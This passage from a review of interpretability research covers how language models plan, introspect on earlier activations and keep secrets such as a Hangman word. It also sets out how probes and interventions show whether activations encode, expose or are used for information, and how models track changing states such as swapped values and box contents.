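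The line break is the same token whichever word Claude is going to rhyme with. If Claude had recomputed the rhyme from the first line at later tokens, the edit at the line break should have had little effect. The experiment therefore supports the idea that later computation uses a result stored at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning in rhymed poetry and question answering into a forward and a backward stage. Lindsey and colleagues similarly describe Claude as planning forward when it considers possible endings in advance, and backward when it chooses earlier words to lead up to one of them.

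They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or Claude may not always make one. In an unedited poem, the plan also follows from the text, so a program could delete the cache and recover the plan by running the network on the text again. The plan is absent from the text in the sense that nobody could find it by reading the words.

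A later experiment at Anthropic shows that Claude can consult earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident.

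Lindsey next added a vector for "bread" to the activations at tokens before the reply. Claude became more likely to say it had meant to say the word, and it made up an explanation. Adding the vector after the reply, while Claude was processing the question about it, had no similar effect. The text was the same in each case, so the difference came from the earlier activations. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still repeat the original sentence, to make sure the vector hadn't overwritten it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in other models.

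Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated text and cache even more strictly. They wrote the first turn of a conversation in advance and added a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "music", only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was computing that turn's cache. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt gave no further explanation, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

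Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the answers. The model could also identify some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, its predictions in a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept the researchers had injected, compared with log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for perfect identification. It identified "programming" nearly every time and never identified "cats" or "bread".

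The results depended heavily on the prompt, and the explanatory document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate. Injection also shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some unrelated questions that confused the model, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. A larger limitation is that no ordinary conversation would have produced these caches. Pearson-Vogel et al. and Lindsey show that a model can answer differently when the cache changes and the text doesn't, but in normal use the same text would come with the same cache.

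### Feeding vectors back instead of tokens

Some experimental models are designed to carry vectors forward. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one. An ordinary model receives the token just sampled as its next input, but this model can receive its top-layer vector instead. It does this for several steps before it returns to writing words.

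A vector can carry much more information than a token. Choosing one of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens passes on at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. Each of the model's vectors has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, although the network may be able to use only a small part of that. Hao and colleagues also argued that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a token commits the model to one.

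The equation Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ) no longer describes such a model if S contains only tokens. After three such steps, the model continues from the prompt and three vectors that do not appear in any transcript. Liu and colleagues proved that an observer may be unable to work out the internal state of this sort of model from its outputs.

If the process is deterministic, the prompt still determines all the vectors, and someone with the weights could recover them by repeating the steps in order. They count as state anyway, just as an interpreter's variables do.

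In an ordinary language model, the only random step is sampling each token. So a model can make a random choice and stick to it later only if some token records the choice. This causes problems in games where the model has to keep a secret.

### Playing Hangman without a word

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the problem with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The model names an object that fits its earlier answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits them just as well. The paper suggests that the model never chose an object, and that its answers only narrowed down the possibilities.

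*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a test. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the player's correct guesses wherever they occur. The model hosts, and a simple program plays against it for four turns, then splits the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, it asks whether the word is a particular candidate. The five candidates include the revealed word, and all of them should fit the board. The model passes only if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

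A second task works the same way, except that the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and the program asks about symptoms. Medical students already practise diagnosis with chatbots, so inconsistent answers could mislead them.

The researchers ran 50 conversations in each condition. The plain models received only the public conversation, because the program discarded any reasoning after each turn. In the second condition, the program kept the reasoning but hid it from the player. In the third, the model had private notes, which an extra call to the model rewrote after every turn. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed.

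| Task | Condition | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | Plain model | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman | Private reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman | Private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis | Plain model | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis | Private reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis | Private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

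The Hangman results also held when the researchers split gpt-oss-120B's conversations after two, six or eight turns. The plain model passed 8% to 18% of the time, while the model with either kind of private text passed at least 94% of the time. When the plain model failed, it usually said yes to several candidates.

The diagnosis results are weaker, partly because the test also counts naming the illness too early as a failure. Qwen3-32B often did this, so its low scores don't show that it had forgotten the illness. The smaller gpt-oss model usually failed by rejecting every candidate, including the illness it had just named.

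Baldelli and colleagues also observed Google's Gemini 3 changing its secret word. The Gemini app shows a summary of the model's reasoning, and in the first turn the summary gave the word as "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and the new summary gave it as "JUNGLE".

Four existing memory systems for chatbots did no better than the plain models on Hangman, scoring between 0% and 14%. They save facts from the public conversation, such as which letters the player has guessed, so they could not save a secret word that never appeared there. The private notes contained the secret and were short, usually under 100 tokens. Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

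These results fit the view of Levy and colleagues well. The private reasoning and the notes are text that the network receives but the player doesn't see. When the program removes that text and runs the network on the public conversation alone, the choice is usually lost. A program that removed the reasoning but kept the cached vectors of the public replies might preserve some trace of the word, as the cached summaries did with the planted digits. Baldelli and colleagues did not test such a program.

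### What the impossibility theorem excludes

Baldelli and colleagues argue that plain models have to fail, and they offer a proof. They consider a host whose reply yₜ depends only on the public conversation so far, Hₜ₋₁, and the player's latest message, xₜ:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the host may draw its reply at random, with probabilities π. The theorem is that no such host can guarantee two properties together. The first is consistency, which means that every reply is correct for a single fixed secret. The second is that the conversation leaves at least one other secret possible until the rules of the game determine the secret.

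Suppose the player has guessed D, A and T, and the board shows `_ _ a _ _ t`. Both "planet" and "quaint" fit. The player guesses E. If the word is "planet", the host should put an E in the fifth place, and if it is "quaint", the host should say there is no E. But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the host's probability of giving each reply is also the same, and it can't be certain to answer correctly in both.

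The argument assumes that the secret could be either word, but the two conditions don't require this. A host that always uses "planet" needs no memory, because it can apply the same rule at every turn. It is consistent, because all its replies are correct for "planet". The board also fits "quaint", so the conversation leaves another word possible. This host satisfies both conditions, so the theorem as stated is false. An opponent who played this host regularly would soon learn the word, but the definition depends only on which words fit the current conversation.

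The proof does establish a narrower claim. If a host could have either of two secrets after exactly the same public conversation, and the correct replies differ, it must have some record of its choice outside that conversation. A host without such a record therefore can't keep a freely chosen secret, such as a word drawn at random before the game and never written down, but it could still keep a secret that it can work out again whenever it needs it.

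Such a secret can differ from game to game. A host could use a fixed rule to turn the exact wording of the player's first message into a word, and apply the rule again at each turn. Different openings would give different words. A transformer could in principle do this in its activations, where the word would be available to later tokens, much as the planned rhyme was. The player would have no practical way to find the word, but someone with the weights could run the network and look for it.

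The low scores therefore reflect how these models behave and are not forced by the architecture alone. When asked to reveal the secret word, gpt-oss-120B most often gave "planet", gpt-oss-20B "python", and the two Qwen models "elephant" and "apple". A model that had used its most common word at every turn would have passed. But a plain model can rule out that word early on. For example, once it has answered that the secret word has no E, "planet" no longer fits and it must switch to another word.

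gpt-oss-120B often chose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, which may explain why it did better on diagnosis than in Hangman. Without a memory system, it passed 26% of the diagnosis conversations, compared with 12% in Hangman. With one of the memory systems, it passed 50% of the diagnosis conversations. It may have passed some of these conversations by arriving at the same illness again in each branch. Asking for the secret in many branches of the same conversation, instead of one, would show how often a model without private text does this.

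## When information found in the activations counts as used

Kontonis and colleagues planted digits in a chain of thought, and a probe could partly recover them even though the model didn't need them. A successful probe can seem to support three claims: that the activations contain some information, that a certain kind of probe can extract it, and that the model acts on it.

### Three definitions

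Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define each claim separately. They study programs that infer a drone's intentions from video, but their definitions also fit language models. Let Z be a property, such as the final value of c, and let h be the activations at some token. The activations encode Z if

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) > δ

I is the mutual information between Z and h. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after observing h. δ is a small positive threshold.

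A class of probes decodes Z if it contains a probe g whose average error is below some tolerance ε:

E[loss(g(h), Z)] < ε

The model uses Z if there are two values, z₁ and z₂, for which

P(y | do(Z = z₁)) ≠ P(y | do(Z = z₂))

Here y is the model's output, and "do" means the experimenter sets the value instead of collecting examples in which it happens to occur.

Activations can encode a property that no probe decodes well. Suppose c is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and one activation is 1 when c=3 and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty about c is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. When the activation is 0, c could be 1 or 2, so one bit of uncertainty remains. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.67 bits. The activation carries 1.58 − 0.67 ≈ 0.92 bits about c, but the best possible probe is right only two-thirds of the time. How well a property can be decoded also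 depends on the class of probes used, as the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT showed.

In the other direction, a good probe does guarantee some encoding. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where L is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. If Z is a yes-or-no property with equal chances, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.3 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about it. A bad probe gives only a low minimum, so its failure is no proof that the information is missing.

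A probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose one activation holds the value of a variable c, another holds the length of the prompt, and the later layers read only the length. A probe could recover c perfectly, but changing the activation that holds c would have no effect on the answer.

The definition of use needs two additions when the question is where a model keeps its state. First, to test one store, the experimenter has to change only h and leave the text alone, because setting Z normally means changing the text, which changes activations everywhere. Second, the output has to change in the way expected from the new value. Otherwise, an edit that just makes the model produce nonsense would count as showing use.

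### Labels a probe can learn by itself

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that a nonlinear probe may memorise its training examples instead of finding the property in the activations. This could easily happen with the swap problems. If the starting values are fixed, there are only nine sequences of two swaps. If a probe is trained on a few hundred problems, its training set will include all nine, and it could learn the answer to each one separately.

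In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy. The researcher gives each word, or here each sequence of swaps, a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones is much less informative than one that scores 93% and 60%.

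Using only simple probes would also prevent much of this memorising, but simple probes can miss information encoded in a complicated form. *Language Models as Models of Language* therefore accepts complex probes if researchers use proper controls.

### Cues already in the words

A probe can also succeed because the words in the input are often enough to predict the answer. In an invented example, a researcher wants to know if a model's activations record whether a box is empty at the end of a story. On 1,000 new stories, the probe is right 90% of the time. A classifier that only counts words such as "put" and "take", with no access to the activations, is right 86% of the time, which is 40 fewer stories.

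Suppose that in 200 of these 1,000 stories, the answer depends on the order of events. The word counter gets 780 of the 800 easy stories right and 80 of these 200 hard ones. The probe gets 780 and 120, so it is right on only 60% of the hard stories, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 stories instead of 1,000, the probe's overall advantage would be four stories, which could easily be chance. The model may still follow the events, but the probe's 90% overall accuracy is poor evidence that it does.

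In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied this kind of baseline to four published results. Other researchers had decoded the locations of places, the years in which historical figures died, descriptions of pain, and the emotions of story characters from language models' activations. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging these vectors over each name, sentence or story removed any effect of word order.

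For places and dates, Barenholtz used the original data, with almost 40,000 places and more than 37,000 people. A second baseline used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, with one vector per place or person. The table covers only the test items that have such a vector. R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

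| What the probe receives | Latitude and longitude, R² | Median error, places | Year of death, R² | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
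| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The result for years of death is the weakest evidence of anything beyond word associations, because the article vectors do about as well as Llama-2. Llama-2 does clearly better on places. But a high R² is easy to reach here, since predicting the average position of each place's country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes is only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors.

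Words can reveal a location without stating it. The names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west are closer to the names of American universities. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every probe did worse at placing it than guessing the average position of the places in the test. With whole historical periods left out, the two language models did slightly better than guessing the average, and the static vectors did worse.

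The pain test measured how often a painful situation scored higher than a control sentence, where guessing would give 50%. Static vectors scored 85% to 88%, and the language models scored 91% to 100%. The models' lead was clearer when the controls described intense pleasure. Static vectors then fell to 66% to 71%, whereas the original study reports that all 25 models could distinguish pain from pleasure.

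The emotion study used stories that never name the emotion, to make sure probes weren't just detecting the word. Its stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used similar ones about 12 emotions. Static vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story that leaves out the word "grief" still contains other words that usually accompany grief.

So static vectors reproduce much of the decoding in all four cases, though the models still do better in some. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already identified which place or person each name refers to and because the test data also comes from Wikipedia. The largest model in the place and date comparison has only 7 billion weights. The comparison also doesn't cover experiments that change a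 model's activations.

Static word vectors are a less plausible explanation for a probe's success when the property is a changing state. If a=1 and b=2 at the start, "Swap a and b, then swap b and c" leaves c=1, while the same swaps in the opposite order leave c=2. Both instructions have the same average word vector, so a probe that receives only this average can't be right about both. A test of such pairs would rule out explanations based on word associations alone.

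*Before the Choice* uses a similar design to test whether activations encode a path that a model did not choose. In an earlier version, a decoder that identified the chosen path could find the target by elimination. The improved version uses pairs of situations in which the choice and the vectors for the candidate paths stay the same but the correct answer changes. A decoder that relies only on the choice and these vectors can be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

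A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, and the strength of the evidence depends on what the probe could have detected. In their drone study, Su and Zhang found a correlation of 0.08 between a probe's predictions and the drone's speed towards or away from the camera. They calculated that their experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the speed might well have been in the activations.

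### Properties that go together

Sometimes a probe predicts one property by detecting another. Most words belong to a single grammatical category, so a probe for nouns and verbs may just be identifying words. One control, conditional probing, compares a probe that receives only the word's identity with one that also receives the activations. Only the second probe's improvement over the first counts as evidence that the activations carry grammatical information beyond the word's identity.

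*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting the activations from known properties. The researchers then remove one group of properties and measure how much more of the variation in the activations is left unexplained. If the predictions get worse when grammar is removed but the words are kept, grammar explains some variation that the words don't.

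In tests of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and several versions of the speech model wav2vec2, grammar made its own contribution to the activations, though a smaller one than the words did. The speech models also showed how misleading decoding scores can be. In the basic version, an ordinary probe identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time, yet speech sounds accounted for more of the activations than speaker identity did. After further training to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker, although a probe could still identify speech sounds from them better than chance.

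The size of a piece of information's contribution to the activations doesn't show whether the model uses it. One number out of 768 may explain very little of the variation and still decide the answer. Shen and colleagues state that their method only observes the activations and can't establish what causes the model's behaviour.

### The same information, read differently

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that information can be decodable from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. The study compares six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. In one test, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

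Laubrock measured how well the models' preference for answering "True" separated true statements from false ones. On this scale, 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative value means that false statements tended to get the stronger preference for "True". Probes reached the maximum in all six base models, but OLMo 2's answers scored only 0.80 and Apertus's scored −0.88. After the first stage of further training, these two scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54, while a probe could decode the truth perfectly throughout. Two other base models, from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, already judged these statements perfectly.

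Another probe, which Laubrock trained on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India," suggests what went wrong. When applied to the negated statements in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked the false ones above the true ones. It had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. If the models relied on the same signal to answer, they would ignore the word "not", even though a different probe could find the correct answer in the same activations.

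Training changed how OLMo 2 encodes the statement, not only how it reads the representation. Laubrock copied activations from the trained version of the model into the base version. At layer 12, copying only the activations at the statement itself produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never produced more than 23%, and most of the change was in the tokens after the statement.

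In a different test, the models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations did well, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. Even so, the models' own answers were often at or below chance, and further training made them worse on average.

Laubrock then trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its answers scored much higher on newspaper articles (2.18) and textbook summaries (1.39), but their score on short chat messages fell to −0.58 because the features that identify AI-written news are misleading in chats. A probe trained on chats could still identify their authors as well as before, so training had changed which of the available information the model's answers depended on.

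### What interventions add and how they fail

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that activations affect an answer. Harding proposes that a model uses the information its activations carry about a property if removing only that information makes the model do worse. Removing the information is hard, and so is leaving everything else intact.

Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers extract it. An edit might stop one probe from finding the information but leave it available in another form. Harding therefore requires the edit to make every successful and plausible probe less certain. A plausible probe might, for instance, be one that is linear or no larger than necessary. The result then depends on whether the researcher has chosen the right probes.

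Removing one piece of information from the activations without changing anything else is difficult because the same numbers carry information about many properties. Harding gives the example of BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it should prefer "waves" to "wave". A researcher might try to remove the information that "man" is singular and accidentally damage the information about which noun is the subject. BERT would then prefer "wave", as the researcher expected, but because of the damage to the subject information. The researcher could check for this by testing whether a probe for the subject still works after the edit.

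Edits can also create activations that the network never produces by itself. Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of the trained version of Apertus with the upper 24 layers of the base version and tested the hybrid on the textbook summaries. The base version scored 0.43 and the trained version −0.04, but the hybrid scored −0.50. When hybrids judged statements about various facts, however, their results stayed close to those of the original models.

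Smaller edits carry the same risk. If a researcher adds a large vector for "true" and the answer changes, the cause may be the vector's size rather than its direction. Laubrock compared such edits with 100 control directions and recorded how many of the edited activations stayed within the range of the unedited ones. These checks are not conclusive, because a change along one direction can affect the output through a different mechanism than the researcher expected.

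The effect of an edit also depends on the layer at which it is made. In OLMo 2, copying the activations at the negated statement had a large effect at layer 12 and none from layer 20 on, because the relevant information had already reached later tokens. A researcher who tested only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the model never used the activations at the statement. An effect at a later token shows that the information has reached that token, but the network may have computed it elsewhere.

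These problems make it very valuable to predict a specific wrong answer, as Prakash and colleagues did. Very few of the many kinds of damage that could stop a model from answering "coffee" would make it answer "beer".

### Wrong but still guiding behaviour

Many philosophers think a representation must carry information, affect behaviour, and be capable of being wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may not be. Smoke that comes from something other than a fire isn't an error. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in this strict sense. Mutual information, by contrast, averages over many cases and allows for exceptions, but it doesn't determine which exceptions are errors.

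Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes a demanding kind of representation. It stands for something in particular, the system uses it according to what it stands for, and it can be wrong. The error must also count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer. Harding sets a more practical standard. A representation is wrong if the later layers, using it as they usually do, process the input as if it had a property it lacks. For example, BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb.

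Not everyone requires that a representation be able to be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that errors in a representation don't always explain failures. A map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, and someone can get lost with a perfect map by holding it upside down. Yetman instead requires information that the system can exploit, that enables reliable behaviour under varied conditions, and that plays a causal role in that behaviour. The examples do show that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. But the Toronto map is still wrong about the side streets, so the examples don't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

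The edits to Othello-GPT's activations meet part of the requirement, because the network's next moves fitted a board that was wrong for the game so far. However, the experimenter introduced that error, and a model making such an error by itself would be more convincing evidence.

In the swap problem, for example, the correct final arrangement is a=2, b=3, c=1. Suppose a model answers that c is 3, and a probe finds a=2, b=1, c=3, the arrangement after only the first swap. If the model is using this wrong arrangement, it should also answer that b is 1, and replacing the activations with those for the correct arrangement should correct both answers. The researcher would also have to show that the later layers normally use these activations as the final arrangement. Otherwise, the activations might correctly represent the arrangement after the first swap, and the model's mistake would be using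 them to answer a question about the final one.

Existing studies of natural errors provide only part of this evidence. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a probe usually found the right answer when gpt-oss-20B gave a wrong one. Those cases look more like a failure to use correct information than a wrong representation. In the remaining cases, either the model's representation or the probe could have been wrong.

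The model that Laubrock trained on news comes closer to showing use. A probe for AI-written news, trained on the original base model, ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Across those messages, the trained model's answers correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 for a model trained on random labels. One would expect this if a signal that is wrong about chats were guiding the answers. To confirm it, an experimenter would have to change that signal for individual chats and check whether the answers changed too.

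## Whether models update a state step by step or work it out when asked

To describe how a language model follows changing facts, we need to know when it works out the state and whether it starts from the previous state or from the events themselves. A shopkeeper, for example, can keep a running total of the day's sales or add up the receipts in the evening. The shopkeeper could also add up all the receipts again after every sale, which gives a correct total at every moment without computing it from the previous total.

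### Permutation tracking

Much of the research on these questions uses permutation tracking, such as following the swaps of a, b and c. The task is hard because no step makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Once a program sets x to 4, earlier lines no longer matter for x, but changing one swap in a list of a hundred always changes the final arrangement. The order of the swaps matters, so a model can't just count them. Permutation tracking is also the standard hard case because, with five or more objects, it is at least as hard as simulating any finite automaton.

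Li and colleagues trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, two families of small transformers, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each step could be any rearrangement, not only a swap. The models had to give the arrangement after every step, so the training determined when they had to work out the state, and the researchers studied how they did it.

### Merging swaps in pairs

The sequential algorithm, which computes each arrangement from the one before, needs a layer for every step and so 100 layers for these sequences. A method called an associative scan, which merges swaps into rules, needs only seven. Each layer merges the rule at a token with the rule from an earlier token, which doubles the number of steps the rule covers. With eight swaps, the tokens hold these rules:

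| Token | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 2 | Swap 2 | Swaps 1–2 | Swaps 1–2 | Swaps 1–2 |
| Swap 4 | Swap 4 | Swaps 3–4 | Swaps 1–4 | Swaps 1–4 |
| Swap 6 | Swap 6 | Swaps 5–6 | Swaps 3–6 | Swaps 1–6 |
| Swap 8 | Swap 8 | Swaps 7–8 | Swaps 5–8 | Swaps 1–8 |

Suppose a=1, b=2 and c=3, and the first four swaps are a with b, b with c, a with c, and a with b. At the second token, layer 1 merges the first two swaps into the rule that a takes b's value, b takes c's and c takes a's. At the fourth token, it merges the last two swaps, which happen to give the same rule. Layer 2 then merges the two rules at the fourth token, so that a takes c's value, b takes a's and c takes b's. Applying this combined rule to the starting values gives a=3, b=1 and c=2.

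The network works out the arrangement after the third swap, a=1, b=3, c=2, because the model has to give it as the answer at the third token, but the calculation at the fourth token doesn't use it. If an experimenter changed that arrangement, the answer at the fourth token should stay the same, whereas a network using the sequential algorithm would get the fourth answer wrong too. The scan is therefore closer to adding up the drawer again after every sale, with some shared subtotals, than to keeping a running total.

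### The parity shortcut

Other models in the same experiments first computed the parity of the arrangement, which is even if an even number of swaps produces it and odd otherwise. In the example, four swaps must end in one of the three even arrangements (1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; or 3, 1, 2). Parity is easy for a transformer to compute because it depends only on how many steps are odd, not on their order. In the early layers of these models, Li and colleagues found attention heads that concentrated on the odd steps.

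The models then used a procedure like the scan to choose among the remaining arrangements, which in the example leads to 3, 1, 2. Both parts were visible in the activations of models trained on three objects. The six arrangements formed the corners of a triangular prism, with the odd ones on one triangular face and the even ones on the other. With five objects, parity only reduces the possibilities from 120 to 60, leaving the scan to choose among those 60.

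### How the researchers told the mechanisms apart

The main test used pairs of sequences that differed only in their first step. At a chosen layer, the researchers copied the activations at the first few tokens from one run into the other. In a scan over eight steps, copying the first token's activations before layer 1 is enough to change the final answer. After layer 1, the copy has to include the first two tokens, after layer 2 the first four, and after layer 3 all eight. With the sequential algorithm, the number of tokens that must be copied would grow by only one per layer. If the network did everything in parallel, only the last token would matter after some fixed number of layers.

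The necessary stretch grew roughly by doubling, as the scan predicts. In the parity models, activations copied at a range of layers moved the answer only partway, to an arrangement with the wrong parity, because by then the parity has reached the last token but the rest of the information is still at earlier tokens.

Linear probes gave the same classification. In five layers, a scan computes the first 32 arrangements in a sequence, while the sequential algorithm computes only about five. The share of arrangements that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models. A probe could also read the parity from early layers in the parity models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the scan models.

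The mechanisms also failed differently on long sequences. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then got much worse. The parity models still gave arrangements of the right parity at lengths where the arrangements were wrong, whereas the scan models began getting both the arrangement and its parity wrong at the same length. The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did.

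Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change it. About half the GPT-2 models learned each mechanism. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the scan, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity mechanism. When a model was first trained to predict parity, it reliably learned the parity mechanism.

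Li and colleagues note that a model could pass these tests without using exactly the algorithms they describe. The tests are better at ruling methods out, and no model showed the signs of step-by-step simulation. None worked fully in parallel either, although a method with a fixed number of layers exists for three objects. Whether models use the same mechanisms on ordinary language remained open.

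### Seven boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, none of which had special training for the task. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". These texts change facts after introducing them, unlike the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues used.

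If a model updates the whole situation as it goes, its activations at the end should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues tested this by training a global probe for each of 100 possible objects to predict which of the seven boxes held it, if any. They also trained local probes to predict only whether an object was in the queried box. Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, and a probe easily gets these right, so the researchers counted only results for objects the text mentioned.

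In CodeLlama, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another set of probes reliably identified which objects the text had mentioned. So at the last word, the activations encoded the contents of the relevant box and a list of objects, but no clear record of what the other boxes held.

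Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant objects from the text in parallel when the question arrives. If the models instead went through the changes to the relevant box one by one across layers after reaching the question, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Probes showed no such order in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B.

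When an instruction adds objects to a box, the network collects them in a way much like the lookbacks in the belief stories. It uses partly different attention heads for the initial description and for later additions, but passes on the objects' positions in the same form.

### A fragile way to remove objects

Removal works differently. The network attaches what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag to the object named in the instruction, which makes the model less likely to give that object as an answer. The probes found the tag at both the object token and the box number token. Erasing it at the object made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect.

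This matters because the token for the object comes before the box number, so the tag the model uses doesn't record which box the instruction was about. The model in effect removes the object everywhere, which always gives the right answer in the original problems because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which removing it everywhere can give a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out.

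| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the box that the instruction names | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| The object returns after its removal | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

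For the first two rows, erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the cases that had gone wrong. The success rate was lower for returning objects, where the model also has to work out which instruction came later.

The two pills are the most convincing case. The hat example is odd because the instruction assumes something false, and a person might also wonder whether the hat had been in Box 0 all along. The returning peach is the most direct test of whether a model follows the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B, the larger model, almost always passed it, so it must have some way of letting a later instruction override the tag. CodeLlama's results fit the proposed mechanism much better.

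### Could the state be spread over many tokens?

The global probes read one token at a time, but a state can be spread across several. A network could store the new contents of each box at the latest instruction about that box. It would then be updating its state at every event, and attention could fetch the right entry when the question came. A probe at the last word would still find only the entry for the relevant box, which is what the probes found.

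Tang and colleagues checked for this by probing each instruction for the updated contents of the boxes it affects, but couldn't decode them. Probes on the other words of the question and on the full stop after the last instruction did no better than probes on the final "the". These results make the most natural version of a spread-out state unlikely, but they don't exclude a state that can only be read by combining several tokens, or one that linear probes miss, as the first linear probes did in Othello-GPT.

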